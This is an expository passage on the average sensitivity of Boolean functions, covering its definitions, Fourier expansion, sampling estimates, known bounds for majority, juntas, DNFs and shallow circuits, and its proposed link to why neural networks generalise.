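# Average sensitivity of Boolean functions and the generalisation of neural networks

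## What sensitivity measures and how it is computed

A Boolean function is a rule that gives each string of n bits one of two outputs. Its sensitivity at a given input is the number of bits that change the output when flipped one at a time, and its average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all inputs. O'Donnell (2021) traces the measure to combinatorics, where Harper proved a bound on it in 1964, and to Karpovsky, who proposed it in 1976 as a measure of computational complexity. Neural network researchers later took it up while trying to explain why trained networks generalise, which means giving correct answers on inputs that were not in their training data.

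Counting the possible functions shows why generalisation needs explaining. There are 2^n strings of n bits and each can have either output, so there are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions on n bits. For n = 7, there are 128 strings and 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38. Suppose a network trains on the correct outputs for 64 of the 128 strings. Then 2^64 functions, about 2 × 10^19, fit the training data perfectly, one for every way of filling in the other 64 outputs. For any unseen string, exactly half of these functions output 1. A learner that picked one of them at random would therefore get about half the unseen strings right, the same as random guessing.

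Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, ran this experiment with a network of 10 layers, each 40 units wide, large enough to compute any function on 7 bits. They trained it to zero error on 64 strings and tested it on the rest. They judged a function's simplicity by how far a compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs. The network did far better than the random learner when the function behind the labels was simple, but poorly when it was very complex. Some unevenness is unavoidable, because every learner performs at chance on unseen strings when averaged over all possible functions. A network that beats chance on some functions must therefore fall below it on others. This leaves open which functions networks favour, and why those are so often the right ones. One proposal is that they favour functions with low average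 sensitivity.

### A network as a Boolean function

A neural network with a yes-or-no output usually computes a real number in its last layer, then outputs 1 if the number is above zero and 0 if not. With fixed weights and strings of n bits as inputs, the network therefore assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2^n strings, so it computes one of the 2^(2^n) Boolean functions on n bits. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) treats the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, in this way. Many settings of the weights give the same function.

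In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) use a margin instead of a single threshold. They count a string as unclassified unless the network's output is above or below zero by a fixed margin. They do this because a network can classify ever longer strings correctly while its confidence shrinks towards zero.

The target function is the function that produced the labels, and the generalisation error is the share of strings on which the network and the target disagree. Papers differ on which strings to count. Mingard and colleagues count only the unseen ones. *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability of disagreement on a string drawn uniformly from all strings, including the training strings. In the 7-bit experiment, a network that fits its 64 training strings and guesses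 on the others has an error of 0.5 by the first definition and 0.25 by the second. With 40 bits and a few thousand training strings, the difference is negligible because about a trillion strings remain unseen.

### Sensitivity on the Hamming cube

The Hamming cube is the set of all n-bit strings, with an edge between two strings when they differ in exactly one bit. For n = 3 it is an ordinary cube with a string at each corner. Every string has n neighbours.

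The string x⊕i is x with its i-th bit flipped. The sensitivity of a function f at the input x is the number of bits i for which f(x) and f(x⊕i) differ. On the cube, this is the number of neighbours of x with the opposite output. It lies between 0 and n. The maximum sensitivity of f is the largest value at any input, the minimum sensitivity is the smallest, and the average sensitivity, AS(f), is the unweighted mean over all 2^n inputs.

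Kövér and colleagues also work with the sensitivity profile, which lists how many inputs have sensitivity 0, how many have sensitivity 1, and so on up to n. The profile determines the maximum, minimum and average sensitivity, but functions with the same average can have different profiles. For example, two functions on two bits both have average sensitivity 1. The first copies the first bit and has sensitivity 1 at all four inputs. The second outputs 1 only on the string 11 and has sensitivity 2 there, 1 at 01 and 10, and 0 at 00.

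The influence of bit i, Infᵢ(f), is the fraction of all inputs for which flipping that bit changes the output. The idea comes from voting. If the bits are votes for two candidates and f is the rule that picks the winner, Infᵢ(f) is the probability that voter i decides the election when the other votes are uniformly random. O'Donnell credits the geneticist Penrose with introducing influence in 1946.

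Average sensitivity equals the sum of the influences, so many papers call it the total influence. We can see that they are equal from a table with a row for each input, a column for each bit, and a mark wherever flipping that bit of that input changes the output. The number of marks in a row is the sensitivity at that input, and the number in a column, divided by 2^n, is the influence of that bit. AS(f) and the sum of the influences therefore both equal the total number of marks divided by 2^n.

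Here is the table for majority on 3 bits, the function that outputs 1 when at least two of the three bits are 1.

| Input | Output | Flip bit 1 | Flip bit 2 | Flip bit 3 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | changes | changes | – | 2 |
| 010 | 0 | changes | – | changes | 2 |
| 011 | 1 | – | changes | changes | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | – | changes | changes | 2 |
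| 101 | 1 | changes | – | changes | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | changes | changes | – | 2 |
| 111 | 1 | – | – | – | 0 |

The rows add up to 12, so the average sensitivity is 12/8 = 1.5. The maximum is 2 and the minimum is 0. Two inputs have sensitivity 0 and six have sensitivity 2, so the profile is (2, 0, 6, 0) and no input has the average value. Each column has four marks, so each bit has influence 4/8 = 1/2, and the three influences also add up to 1.5.

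Dividing AS(f) by n gives the normalised sensitivity, the chance that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output. It runs from 0 to 1, so it can be used to compare functions with inputs of different lengths. It is also the fraction of the cube's edges whose two ends have different outputs. For 3-bit majority, this is 6 of the 12 edges. Gu, Li and Xu (2026), in *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions*, study the graph formed by these edges alone. Its average degree, the average number of edges at a corner, is AS(f), which for 3-bit majority is 2 × 6/8 = 1.5.

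Padding an input with irrelevant bits leaves the average sensitivity unchanged but pushes the normalised sensitivity towards zero. The voting system of the Nassau County board in New York is an example. The lawyer Banzhaf, who had independently rediscovered influence, sued the board over it in 1965. O'Donnell gives the weights as 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2, with more than 58 needed to win. Any two of the three largest blocs have at least 59 between them, while one large bloc and all three small ones have at most 56. The three small blocs therefore never affect the result, and the rule is 3-bit majority on the first three. The influences are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 and 0, so the average sensitivity is still 1.5. The normalised sensitivity drops from 0.5 to 0.25 because half of the flips now change a bit that doesn't affect the output.

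Papers use the unqualified word "sensitivity" for different quantities. Peters and colleagues use it for the total influence, Bhattamishra and colleagues use it in their experiments for the normalised version, and Gu and colleagues use it for the maximum sensitivity over all inputs. For 3-bit majority, these values are 1.5, 0.5 and 2, respectively.

### Writing a function as a sum of parities

Average sensitivity can also be computed from a function's Fourier expansion, and much of the theory about neural networks uses this method. To define the expansion, we recode the bits of both inputs and outputs so that 0 becomes +1 and 1 becomes −1. The parity of a set S of bits is then their product, which is +1 when an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. The parity of the empty set is the constant 1. With n bits there are 2^n such sets, and every function on the Hamming cube can be written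 in exactly one way as a sum of their parities, each multiplied by some number. This sum is the function's Fourier expansion, and the number multiplying the parity of S is the Fourier coefficient f̂(S).

For majority on 3 bits the expansion is

Maj₃(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

Three +1s give 3/2 − 1/2 = 1. Two +1s and one −1 give 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Changing the sign of every bit changes the sign of the result, so the other four inputs give −1.

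Each coefficient is the average, over all inputs, of the function multiplied by the corresponding parity. The first bit agrees with the majority on six of the eight inputs and disagrees on two, so its coefficient is (6 − 2)/8 = 1/2. The parity of all three bits agrees with the majority only on the two unanimous inputs, so its coefficient is (2 − 6)/8 = −1/2. The method works because different parities are orthogonal. The product of two different parities is the parity of the bits that appear in exactly one of them. Any parity of at least one bit averages to zero, because it is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half.

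Orthogonality also implies Parseval's theorem. When the expansion is squared and averaged over all inputs, the cross terms vanish, so the average of the function's square equals the sum of its squared coefficients. A function with outputs −1 and +1 has a square of 1 everywhere, so its squared coefficients are shares that add up to 1. The Fourier weight at degree d is the total share belonging to parities of exactly d bits. Majority on 3 bits has weight 3/4 at degree 1 and 1/4 at degree 3.

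Deriving the formula for average sensitivity takes three steps. The first is to define the derivative of f for each bit i as half the difference between f with that bit set to +1 and f with that bit set to −1. The derivative is +1 or −1 when flipping the bit changes the output, and 0 otherwise. Its square is therefore the mark in the table above, and the average of the square is the influence of bit i.

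Second, take the derivative of the expansion term by term. A parity that does not involve bit i is the same for both settings and drops out. A parity that does involve it loses the factor xᵢ and keeps its coefficient. For 3-bit majority the derivative in the first bit is ½ − ½x₂x₃, which is 0 when the other two bits agree and 1 when they differ. That is just when the first voter decides. By Parseval's theorem the average square of the derivative is the sum of the squared coefficients it contains, so

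Infᵢ(f) = Σ f̂(S)², over all sets S that contain i.

In the example this is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, as before.

Third, add up over all bits. A set S turns up once for each bit in it, |S| times in all, and so

AS(f) = Σ |S| · f̂(S)², over all sets S of bits.

For 3-bit majority, each single bit contributes 1 × 1/4 and the set of all three bits contributes 3 × 1/4, so the average sensitivity is 1.5.

Average sensitivity is thus the average size of the parities in a function, each weighted by its share, so it is low when most of the weight is on small sets of bits. The formula also helps catch errors. In the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, O'Donnell (2012) gives the weights of 3-bit majority as 1/2 for degree 1 and 1/2 for degree 3. That must be a slip, since the average sensitivity would then be ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, when it is actually 3/2.

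### The factor of one quarter

Some definitions of sensitivity include a factor of 1/4. Kövér and colleagues, whose functions output 0 or 1, sum |f(x) − f(x⊕i)|² over the bits i, so a flip contributes 1 if it changes the output and 0 otherwise. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) uses outputs of −1 and +1. A flip that changes the output then gives a squared difference of 4, which the factor of 1/4 reduces to 1. The same 1/4 comes from squaring the one-half in the derivative. Both definitions give the same count for functions with two output values.

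Both also apply to functions with real outputs, where the result is no longer a count. Hahn and Rofin's example is the mean of n bits, each −1 or +1. Flipping a bit changes the mean by 2/n. The square of that change is 4/n², a quarter of which is 1/n², and summing over all n bits gives 1/n. For three bits, the mean therefore has an average sensitivity of 1/3, compared with 1.5 for majority, even though majority is just the sign of the mean. Doubling every output of a real-valued function also quadruples its average sensitivity, but doesn't change the answers obtained by thresholding at zero. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) gives the problem with real-valued functions as one reason for instead using noise stability, which measures how well outputs agree when noise disturbs every bit independently.

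Constants vary in pure mathematics as well. *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture* (2026) defines total influence by redrawing a bit at random instead of flipping it, and omits the factor of 1/4, so its Fourier formula has a factor of 2. With fair bits and outputs of −1 and +1, majority on 3 bits would have a total influence of 3 under this definition. Working out this example in each paper's convention is a useful check before comparing numbers across papers.

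### Estimating it by sampling

Calculating sensitivity exactly requires the output on all 2^n strings. For a neural network, this is feasible at n = 20 (about a million strings) but not at n = 40 (about 10^12). For larger n, we can estimate sensitivity by sampling. We draw a string uniformly at random, draw one of its n bits uniformly at random, and run the network on the string with and without that bit flipped. We record 1 if the two outputs differ and 0 if they agree. The probability of a 1 is by definition the normalised sensitivity, so the mean of many records estimates it.

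By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the mean of m independent records between 0 and 1 misses the true value by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2mt²). For an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, this bound must be at most 0.05 when t = 0.01. That requires m ≥ ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 pairs of a string and a bit, with two runs of the network for each pair. The required sample size does not depend on the number of bits, so it is the same for 20 bits as for 20,000.

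For inputs longer than 10 bits, Bhattamishra and colleagues instead draw 10,000 strings and average the sensitivity over them. These sensitivities, divided by n, also lie between 0 and 1, so the same inequality guarantees an error below 0.014 with 95% confidence. Each string requires n + 1 runs of the network instead of two, but the error is usually smaller than this bound because each value already averages over all n flips.

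An error of 0.01 on the normalised scale is an error of 0.01 × n in the average sensitivity itself. For 20 bits that is 0.2. For 200 bits it is 2, which is useless for a function whose average sensitivity is 1. Estimating that function's normalised sensitivity, 0.005, to within 10% takes roughly 76,000 pairs by the usual normal approximation. In general, according to *Approximating the noise sensitivity of a monotone Boolean function* (2019), plain sampling needs on the order of n/(AS(f) · ε²) samples for a relative error of ε. No method can do much better for general functions, because Ron, Rubinfeld and colleagues proved in *Approximating the influence of a monotone Boolean function in O(√n) query complexity* (2011) that even an estimate within a constant factor takes on the order of n/AS(f) evaluations. They found a faster method only for monotone functions, whose output never falls from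 1 to 0 when an input bit rises from 0 to 1. That method reduces the n in n/AS(f) to about √n.

Random sampling does not reliably estimate maximum sensitivity. A function on 40 bits that outputs 1 on a single string has sensitivity 40 at that string, 1 at its 40 neighbours and 0 at the roughly one trillion other strings. A sample of any practical size would almost certainly contain only strings with sensitivity 0. The resulting estimate of 0 would be very close to the true average but 40 below the true maximum.

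## Known values and bounds, from dictators to parity

Short arguments give the exact average sensitivities of the most common functions in this subject, so sampling is unnecessary for them. In the table below, C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. The last column gives each value for n = 21, with k = 3 for functions that depend on only k of the bits.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Maximum sensitivity | Average for n = 21, k = 3 |
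|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND or OR of k bits | 2k/2^k | k | 0.75 |
| Dictator (copies one bit) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random function of k given bits | k/2 on average | at most k | 1.5 |
| Parity of k bits | k | k | 3 |
| Majority, n odd | n · C(n−1, (n−1)/2)/2^(n−1), or about √(2n/π) | (n+1)/2 | 3.70 |
| Random function of all n bits | n/2 on average | almost always n or n−1 | 10.5 |
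| Parity of all n bits | n | n | 21 |

### Functions of a few bits

Flipping an input bit never changes the output of a constant function, so its average sensitivity is 0. A dictator has sensitivity 1 at every input. Flipping any bit changes parity, so its average sensitivity is n, the highest possible.

The AND of k bits outputs 1 only when all k bits are 1. Flipping one bit changes the output only if the other k−1 are all 1, which has probability 1/2^(k−1). Summing over the k bits gives an average sensitivity of k/2^(k−1). OR has the same average sensitivity, by the same argument with zeros in place of ones. The value is 1 for k = 1 and k = 2, and falls to 0.02 by k = 10, because the AND of ten bits is almost always 0.

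A k-junta, which some papers call a k-sparse function, is a function whose output depends on at most k of the n bits. Its sensitivity is at most k at every input, so its average sensitivity is also at most k. The average equals k only if flipping any one of the k bits changes the output at every input. Any setting of those bits can be reached from all zeros by flipping one bit for each one it contains, so the output depends only on whether the number of ones is odd or even, and the function is the parity of the k bits or its negation.

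Most k-juntas are well below this limit. Suppose we choose a function of k given bits by tossing a coin for its output on each of their 2^k settings. Flipping one of the k bits leads to a setting whose output was tossed separately, so the output changes half the time, and the expected average sensitivity is k/2. Schober and Bossert (2018), in *Analysis of random Boolean networks using the average sensitivity*, credit this result to Bernasconi and use it to study networks of random gates, a model of how genes regulate each other. Almost all gates settle into a fixed state if each reads two others, which gives an expected average sensitivity of 1, but many never settle if each reads three, which raises it to 1.5.

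A junta has low average sensitivity. In the other direction, Friedgut's theorem shows that a function whose average sensitivity stays below a fixed number as n grows must be close to a junta.

### Majority and single neurons

For odd n, a voter decides a majority vote when the other n−1 votes split evenly. This happens in C(n−1, (n−1)/2) of the 2^(n−1) possible cases, and multiplying that fraction by n gives the average sensitivity in the table. For n = 3 it is 3 × 2/4 = 1.5, as before. Stirling's approximation gives √(2n/π), or about 0.8√n. For 101 bits the exact value is 8.04 and the approximation is 8.02. According to O'Donnell, majority on an even number of bits has the same average sensitivity as majority on one bit fewer.

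This average combines two kinds of input. If one side wins by a single vote, flipping any of its (n+1)/2 votes changes the result, so the sensitivity is (n+1)/2. If it wins by more, no single flip changes the result and the sensitivity is 0. With 101 bits, about 16% of strings have sensitivity 51 and the rest have sensitivity 0. Hahn and Rofin give the sensitivity at almost balanced strings as n, which is a slip, since flipping a vote for the losing side only widens the margin. Kövér and colleagues give the correct maximum. The slip is harmless for Hahn and Rofin's purposes because they need only the order of growth, and (n+1)/2 also grows in proportion to n.

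No monotone function has a higher average sensitivity than majority. O'Donnell's proof uses the −1 and +1 coding. For a monotone function f, raising a bit never lowers the output, so the derivative in bit i is always 0 or 1 and equals its own square. The influence of the bit is therefore just the average of the derivative, which is the Fourier coefficient of that single bit, or the average of f(x) · xᵢ. Summing over the bits gives

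AS(f) = the average of f(x) · (x₁ + … + xₙ).

For each input x, the sum in brackets is a fixed number, and f(x) can only keep or reverse its sign. The average is largest when f(x) always has the same sign as the sum, which makes f the majority function.

In voting terms, f(x) · (x₁ + … + xₙ) is the number of votes for the winner minus the number for the loser. The average sensitivity of a monotone voting rule is therefore the winner's average lead, which is largest when the candidate with more votes always wins. With 101 voters, the average lead under majority rule is about eight votes.

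The same limit applies to linear threshold functions, which output 1 when a weighted sum of the bits exceeds a threshold. If no weight is negative, such a function is monotone. If some are negative, swapping 0 and 1 in the corresponding bits makes those weights positive without changing any sensitivity. A single artificial neuron with a yes-or-no output is a linear threshold function, so its average sensitivity is at most about 0.8√n. On 10,000 bits, flipping a random bit of a random input changes the neuron's output at most 0.8% of the time. For two bits the limit is 1, but parity has average sensitivity 2, so a single neuron cannot compute the parity of two bits.

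### Random functions

Nearly all Boolean functions have an average sensitivity very close to n/2. If a function's output on each of the 2^n strings is chosen by a fair coin toss, each of the n · 2^(n−1) edges of the Hamming cube has different outputs at its two ends with probability 1/2. These events are pairwise independent, even for edges that share a string, so their variances add. The number of edges with different outputs therefore has mean n · 2^(n−1)/2 and variance n · 2^(n−1)/4. Dividing this number by 2^(n−1) gives the average sensitivity, which has mean n/2 and standard deviation √(n/2^(n+1)).

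The average sensitivity of a uniformly random Boolean function on 20 bits has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 0.003. Even on 7 bits, the size used in the experiment by Mingard and colleagues, the standard deviation is only 0.17 around a mean of 3.5. Majority on 7 bits has an average sensitivity of 2.19, about eight standard deviations below the mean.

McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to quantities that depend on many independent choices, gives a sharper estimate of how rare low values are. Changing the output on one string changes the average sensitivity by at most n/2^(n−1), so the share of functions with average sensitivity n/2 − t or less is at most exp(−t² · 2^(n−1)/n²). For n = 20, fewer than one function in 10^569 has an average sensitivity of 9 or less. High values are just as rare. If we reverse a function's output on every string with an odd number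 of ones, the bit flips that changed the output no longer do, and all the others now do. The average sensitivity goes from AS(f) to n − AS(f), which pairs each low-sensitivity function with a high-sensitivity one.

The maximum sensitivity of a random function is much less informative. The chance that all n neighbours of a given string have the opposite output is 1/2^n. On average, one of the 2^n strings has sensitivity n and another n have sensitivity n−1, so the maximum is almost always n or n−1.

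Random functions have lower average sensitivity when their outputs are biased towards 0 or 1. If each output is independently 1 with probability p, the expected average sensitivity is 2np(1−p) (Schober and Bossert). For 20 bits and p = 0.01 this is about 0.4, less than that of a dictator, even though the function has no structure beyond being mostly 0. Because biased outputs alone can produce a low average sensitivity, it makes sense to compare it with the function's variance.

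### Bounds from balance and degree

If a function has one output on a share α of all strings and the other on the rest, its variance in the −1 and +1 coding is 4α(1−α). This is 1 for a balanced function, which has each output on half the strings, and 0 for a constant. In Fourier terms, the variance is the total weight on all non-empty sets of bits. The average sensitivity adds up the same weights, each multiplied by the size of its set. The size is at least 1 and at most the degree of the function, meaning the size of the largest set with a non-zero coefficient. Therefore

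variance ≤ average sensitivity ≤ degree × variance.

The lower bound, the Poincaré inequality, implies that a balanced function has average sensitivity of at least 1. O'Donnell notes that only dictators and their negations attain that minimum. Parity on all n bits has degree n and variance 1, and it attains the upper bound of n. Majority on 3 bits has degree 3 and variance 1, so its average sensitivity of 1.5 lies between the bounds of 1 and 3. By Huang's theorem, the degree is at most the square of the maximum sensitivity.

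For lopsided functions the Poincaré inequality is weak. The AND of 10 bits has variance 0.004 but average sensitivity 0.02. The edge-isoperimetric inequality closes this gap. If α is the share of strings with the rarer output, it states that

AS(f) ≥ 2α · log₂(1/α).

The lower bound on average sensitivity follows from the fact that M strings in the cube can have at most (M/2) · log₂ M edges among themselves. Let A be the set of strings with the rarer output, so that M = α · 2^n. Each string in A is on n edges, and on average at most log₂ M of these lead to other strings in A. The rest, on average at least n − log₂ M = log₂(1/α) per string, lead out of A, and the two ends of each such edge have different outputs. Multiplying by M and dividing by 2^(n−1) gives the bound, 2α · log₂(1/α). For the AND of k bits, α is 1/2^k and the average sensitivity is exactly the bound, 2k/2^k, so no function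 that outputs 1 on the same fraction of inputs has a lower average sensitivity.

Hamming balls, the sets of all strings within some number of flips of a centre, do not always have the smallest boundaries when boundaries are measured in edges, as they are for average sensitivity. The strings on which majority outputs 1 form a Hamming ball containing half the cube, with average sensitivity of about 0.8√n. The strings whose first bit is 1 also make up half the cube, but their average sensitivity is 1. *Influence and Stability* (Bun, 2022) names Hamming balls as the sets with the smallest boundaries, which is correct if the boundary consists of strings rather than edges.

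### Narrow formulas

Limits on how a function can be written also limit its average sensitivity. A k-DNF formula is an OR of terms, each an AND of at most k bits or negated bits. A k-CNF formula is an AND of clauses, each an OR of at most k bits or negated bits.

A k-DNF has an average sensitivity of at most 2k. When its output is 1, at least one term is true, and flipping a bit outside that term leaves it true. The sensitivity is therefore at most k at every input with output 1. If two inputs differ in one bit and have different outputs, exactly one of them has output 1, so the inputs with output 1 account for half of the total sensitivity. If they make up a share α of all inputs, the average sensitivity is at most 2αk, and so at most 2k.

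Boppana proved in 1997 that the average sensitivity of a k-DNF is at most 2k, and Traxler lowered the bound to 1.062k in 2009. Amano (2011), in *Tight Bounds on the Average Sensitivity of k-CNF*, reduced it to k, which is optimal because the parity of k bits is a k-DNF with average sensitivity k. He proved the bound for CNF, and the DNF case follows by negating the function. The proof uses a procedure that sets the bits in random order to search for an input with output 1. If the clauses and the bits already set allow only one value for a bit, the procedure uses that value. Otherwise it chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability.

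Let x be an input with output 1, and consider a bit whose flip would change the output. Some clause is true only because of that bit. The clause has at most k bits, so with probability at least 1/k this bit comes last among them and the clause forces its value. The expected number of forced bits when producing x is then at least s/k, where s is the sensitivity at x. Each forced bit replaces a coin toss, which doubles the chance of producing x, so an order with a forced bits produces x with probability 2^a/2^n. Since 2^a ≥ 2a for every whole number a, averaging over the orders gives a probability of at least 2s/(k · 2^n). These probabilities add up to at most 1 over all inputs with output 1, so the sensitivities of those inputs add up to at most k · 2^(n−1). Those inputs account for half of the total sensitivity, so the average sensitivity is at most k.

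A function can depend on many bits and still satisfy a small bound of this kind. The tribes function, which Ben-Or and Linial introduced in 1985, divides the bits into groups and outputs 1 if at least one group is all ones. With 32 groups of 5 bits, it is a 5-DNF that depends on all 160 bits. A bit decides the output when the other four in its group are 1 and no other group is all ones, which happens for 2.3% of inputs. The average sensitivity is therefore 3.7, compared with about 10 for majority on 160 bits.

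Rossman (2017) also bounded average sensitivity by the number of terms. If a DNF has m terms of any width and outputs 1 on a share α of strings, its average sensitivity is at most 2α · log₂(m/α). Parity on n bits has average sensitivity n and α = 1/2, so n is at most log₂(2m), and m must be at least 2^(n−1). This is exactly the number of terms needed to list every string with an odd number of ones.

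### Shallow circuits

A DNF is a circuit with two layers of gates, and similar bounds hold for circuits with any fixed number of layers. These circuits consist of AND and OR gates, each with any number of inputs, and can use negated input bits. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates on a path from input to output.

Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved in *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability* (1993) that a circuit of depth d and size M has total Fourier weight of at most 2M · 2^(−t^(1/d)/20) above degree t. Almost all the weight is therefore on small sets of bits, so the average sensitivity is low. Boppana sharpened this in 1997. As Rossman states the theorem in *The Average Sensitivity of Bounded-Depth Formulas* (2015), circuits of depth d+1 and size s have average sensitivity of at most (c · log s)^d for some constant c.

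The proof combines three facts. First, a decision tree reads bits one at a time, choosing each bit based on what it has read so far. Flipping an unread bit doesn't change the output, so a function's average sensitivity is at most the depth of any decision tree that computes it. Second, suppose we leave each bit free with probability p and fix the others at random. Each bit whose flip would change the output stays free with probability p, so the average sensitivity becomes, in expectation, p times its original value. Third, by Håstad's switching lemma, if a gate combines functions with decision trees of depth at most k, the probability that the restricted gate needs a tree of depth ℓ or more is at most (5pk)^ℓ.

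We can then simplify the circuit layer by layer. After the first layer, each round leaves about one in 10 · log s of the remaining bits free. At the end, the remaining function typically has a decision tree of small constant depth, so its average sensitivity is also a small constant. The d rounds have divided the average sensitivity by about (10 · log s)^d, so the original value was at most a constant times (10 · log s)^d.

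Parity has average sensitivity n, so a circuit of depth d+1 that computes it must have size at least 2^(n^(1/d)/c). Håstad proved this limit in 1986, and Rossman notes that circuits of nearly this size can compute parity. The same reasoning gives a weaker limit for majority, about 2^(n^(1/(2d))/c), because its average sensitivity is only about 0.8√n. Rossman improved Boppana's bound to (c · log(s)/d)^d for formulas, which are circuits where each gate feeds into only one other. *Sensitivity Lower Bounds via Locally Testable Codes* (2026) applies both bounds to show that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size cannot find nearly satisfying inputs for every satisfiable 3-CNF.

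The lower bounds on circuit size are strong only for long inputs. With Linial and colleagues' constants, a depth-2 circuit needs more than 2^49 gates to compute the parity of a million bits, but for 40 bits the bound is less than one gate.

Low average sensitivity does not guarantee a small shallow circuit either. Hatami asked whether such circuits can at least approximate every function with average sensitivity log n, and *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits* (2016) shows that they cannot. According to *A tighter grip on circuit depth* (2015), there are monotone functions with average sensitivity on the order of log n for which such circuits do hardly better than guessing.

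The circuit bounds do not limit neural networks either, because neurons can compute threshold functions other than AND and OR. A network with n hidden neurons can compute the parity of n inputs if the j-th neuron outputs 1 when at least j inputs are 1. The network then adds the outputs of the odd-numbered neurons and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones, which gives 1 for an odd number of ones and 0 for an even number. Each hidden neuron has an average sensitivity of at most about 0.8√n, but the whole network's is n.

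## The argument that low sensitivity means simplicity, and that simplicity means generalisation

The argument is that functions with low average sensitivity are provably simple, that a learner that returns simple functions needs few examples, and that the functions people want networks to learn also have low average sensitivity. If networks favour such functions too, it is not surprising that they generalise. Theorems support the first claim, provided we allow some errors. The second holds much better for maximum sensitivity than for average sensitivity, and the third is empirical.

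### Weight on small sets of bits

Average sensitivity is the sum of |S| · f̂(S)² over all sets S of bits. Each set of more than d bits contributes more than d times its weight to this sum, so

Fourier weight above degree d ≤ AS(f)/d.

A function with average sensitivity 4 therefore has at least three quarters of its weight on sets of at most 16 bits, however long its input is. A random function on 40 bits has about 13% of its weight on such sets.

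Suppose we drop every term above degree d from the expansion. By Parseval's theorem, the average squared difference between f and the remaining polynomial equals the dropped weight. Wherever the polynomial has the wrong sign, it differs from f by at least 1, so the fraction of inputs where its sign is wrong is at most the dropped weight. So if f has average sensitivity 4, the sign of some polynomial of degree at most 16 agrees with f on at least 75% of inputs.

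A function can have most of its Fourier weight at low degrees without having low average sensitivity. Majority on n bits has average sensitivity of about 0.8√n, but O'Donnell shows that for large n, at most a fraction ε of its weight lies above degree 9/ε², which does not depend on n. For ε = 0.25, that degree is 144. The bound from average sensitivity gives a degree of about 3.2√n, which is higher than 144 once n exceeds roughly 2,000.

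### Friedgut's theorem

A polynomial of degree 16 can still involve every bit. But Friedgut proved in 1998 that a function f of low average sensitivity is also close to a junta, a function that depends on only a few bits. For any ε > 0, some function that depends on at most 2^(O(AS(f)/ε)) bits agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs, where O(·) hides a constant factor.

The proof in O'Donnell's textbook keeps the set J of bits whose influence is at least some threshold τ and shows that the others hardly matter. The influences add up to AS(f), so J contains at most AS(f)/τ bits.

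Now take a bit i outside J. The derivative of f in that bit is non-zero on only a small share of inputs, namely Infᵢ(f). A theorem called hypercontractivity implies that such a function has little weight on small sets. In this case it gives

Σ (1/3)^(|S|−1) · f̂(S)² ≤ Infᵢ(f)^(3/2), over all sets S that contain i.

For a bit with influence 0.0001, the right-hand side is one hundredth of the influence. Most of the influence must therefore come from large sets, whose terms are shrunk by the factor (1/3)^(|S|−1).

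Adding these inequalities over all bits outside J gives at most √τ · AS(f) on the right. Every set of at most k bits that includes a bit outside J has a factor of at least 3^(1−k) on the left. Such sets therefore have total weight of at most 3^(k−1) · √τ · AS(f), which is below ε if τ = ε²/(AS(f)² · 9^k). Sets of more than k bits have total weight of at most ε if k = AS(f)/ε. All but at most 2ε of the weight is then on subsets of J, and the sign of that part of the expansion is a junta that disagrees with f on at most a fraction 2ε of inputs. A more careful choice of the rounding threshold reduces this to ε.

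The number of bits in J is at most AS(f)³ · 9^k/ε², a bound that stays fixed as n grows. For average sensitivity 4 and ε = 0.25, the bound is about 2 × 10^18, so it doesn't restrict a function on 40 bits. O'Donnell notes that the exponential dependence on average sensitivity is necessary.

### Why simple functions need fewer examples

The usual reason for expecting a simple function to generalise is that there are few simple functions. Suppose the target belongs to a set F of functions, and the learner returns any member of F that fits m random examples. A function that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs fits all m examples with probability at most (1−ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). The chance that any such function in F survives is at most |F| · e^(−εm). This is at most δ if

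m ≥ (ln|F| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

For example, there are 91,390 parities of exactly 4 of 40 bits. A wrong parity matches the label of a random example half the time, so 21 random examples rule out all the wrong ones with probability above 95%.

This reasoning does not work for average sensitivity, because too many functions have low average sensitivity. For example, with a balanced target on 40 bits and 2,500 training strings, a function h can output 1 everywhere except on the roughly 1,250 training strings with label 0. Then h fits the training data perfectly and is wrong on half of the unseen strings, yet its average sensitivity is at most 2 × 40 × 1,250/2^40, or about 10⁻⁷. A network could memorise thousands of exceptions in this way while barely raising its average sensitivity. Low average sensitivity and zero training error therefore do not by themselves guarantee that a trained network generalises.

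### The low-degree algorithm

The low-degree algorithm, which goes back to Linial, Mansour and Nisan, can guarantee generalisation if the target has low average sensitivity.

1. Choose a degree d, and list all sets S of at most d bits.
2. For each S, average the label times the parity of S over the training examples. This estimates f̂(S), which is the same average over all inputs.
3. Add up the parities, each multiplied by its estimated coefficient, and output the sign of the sum.

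The same batch of examples can be used to estimate every coefficient. The prediction for a new string is then a weighted vote of the training labels, where each example's weight depends only on how many bits differ between it and the new string (O'Donnell sets this as an exercise).

By Parseval's theorem, the average squared error of the sum is the squared error of the estimated coefficients plus the weight above degree d. Each estimate is a mean of m values of −1 or +1, so its expected squared error is at most 1/m. If there are N sets on the list, the expected share of wrong answers is therefore at most

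N/m + AS(f)/d.

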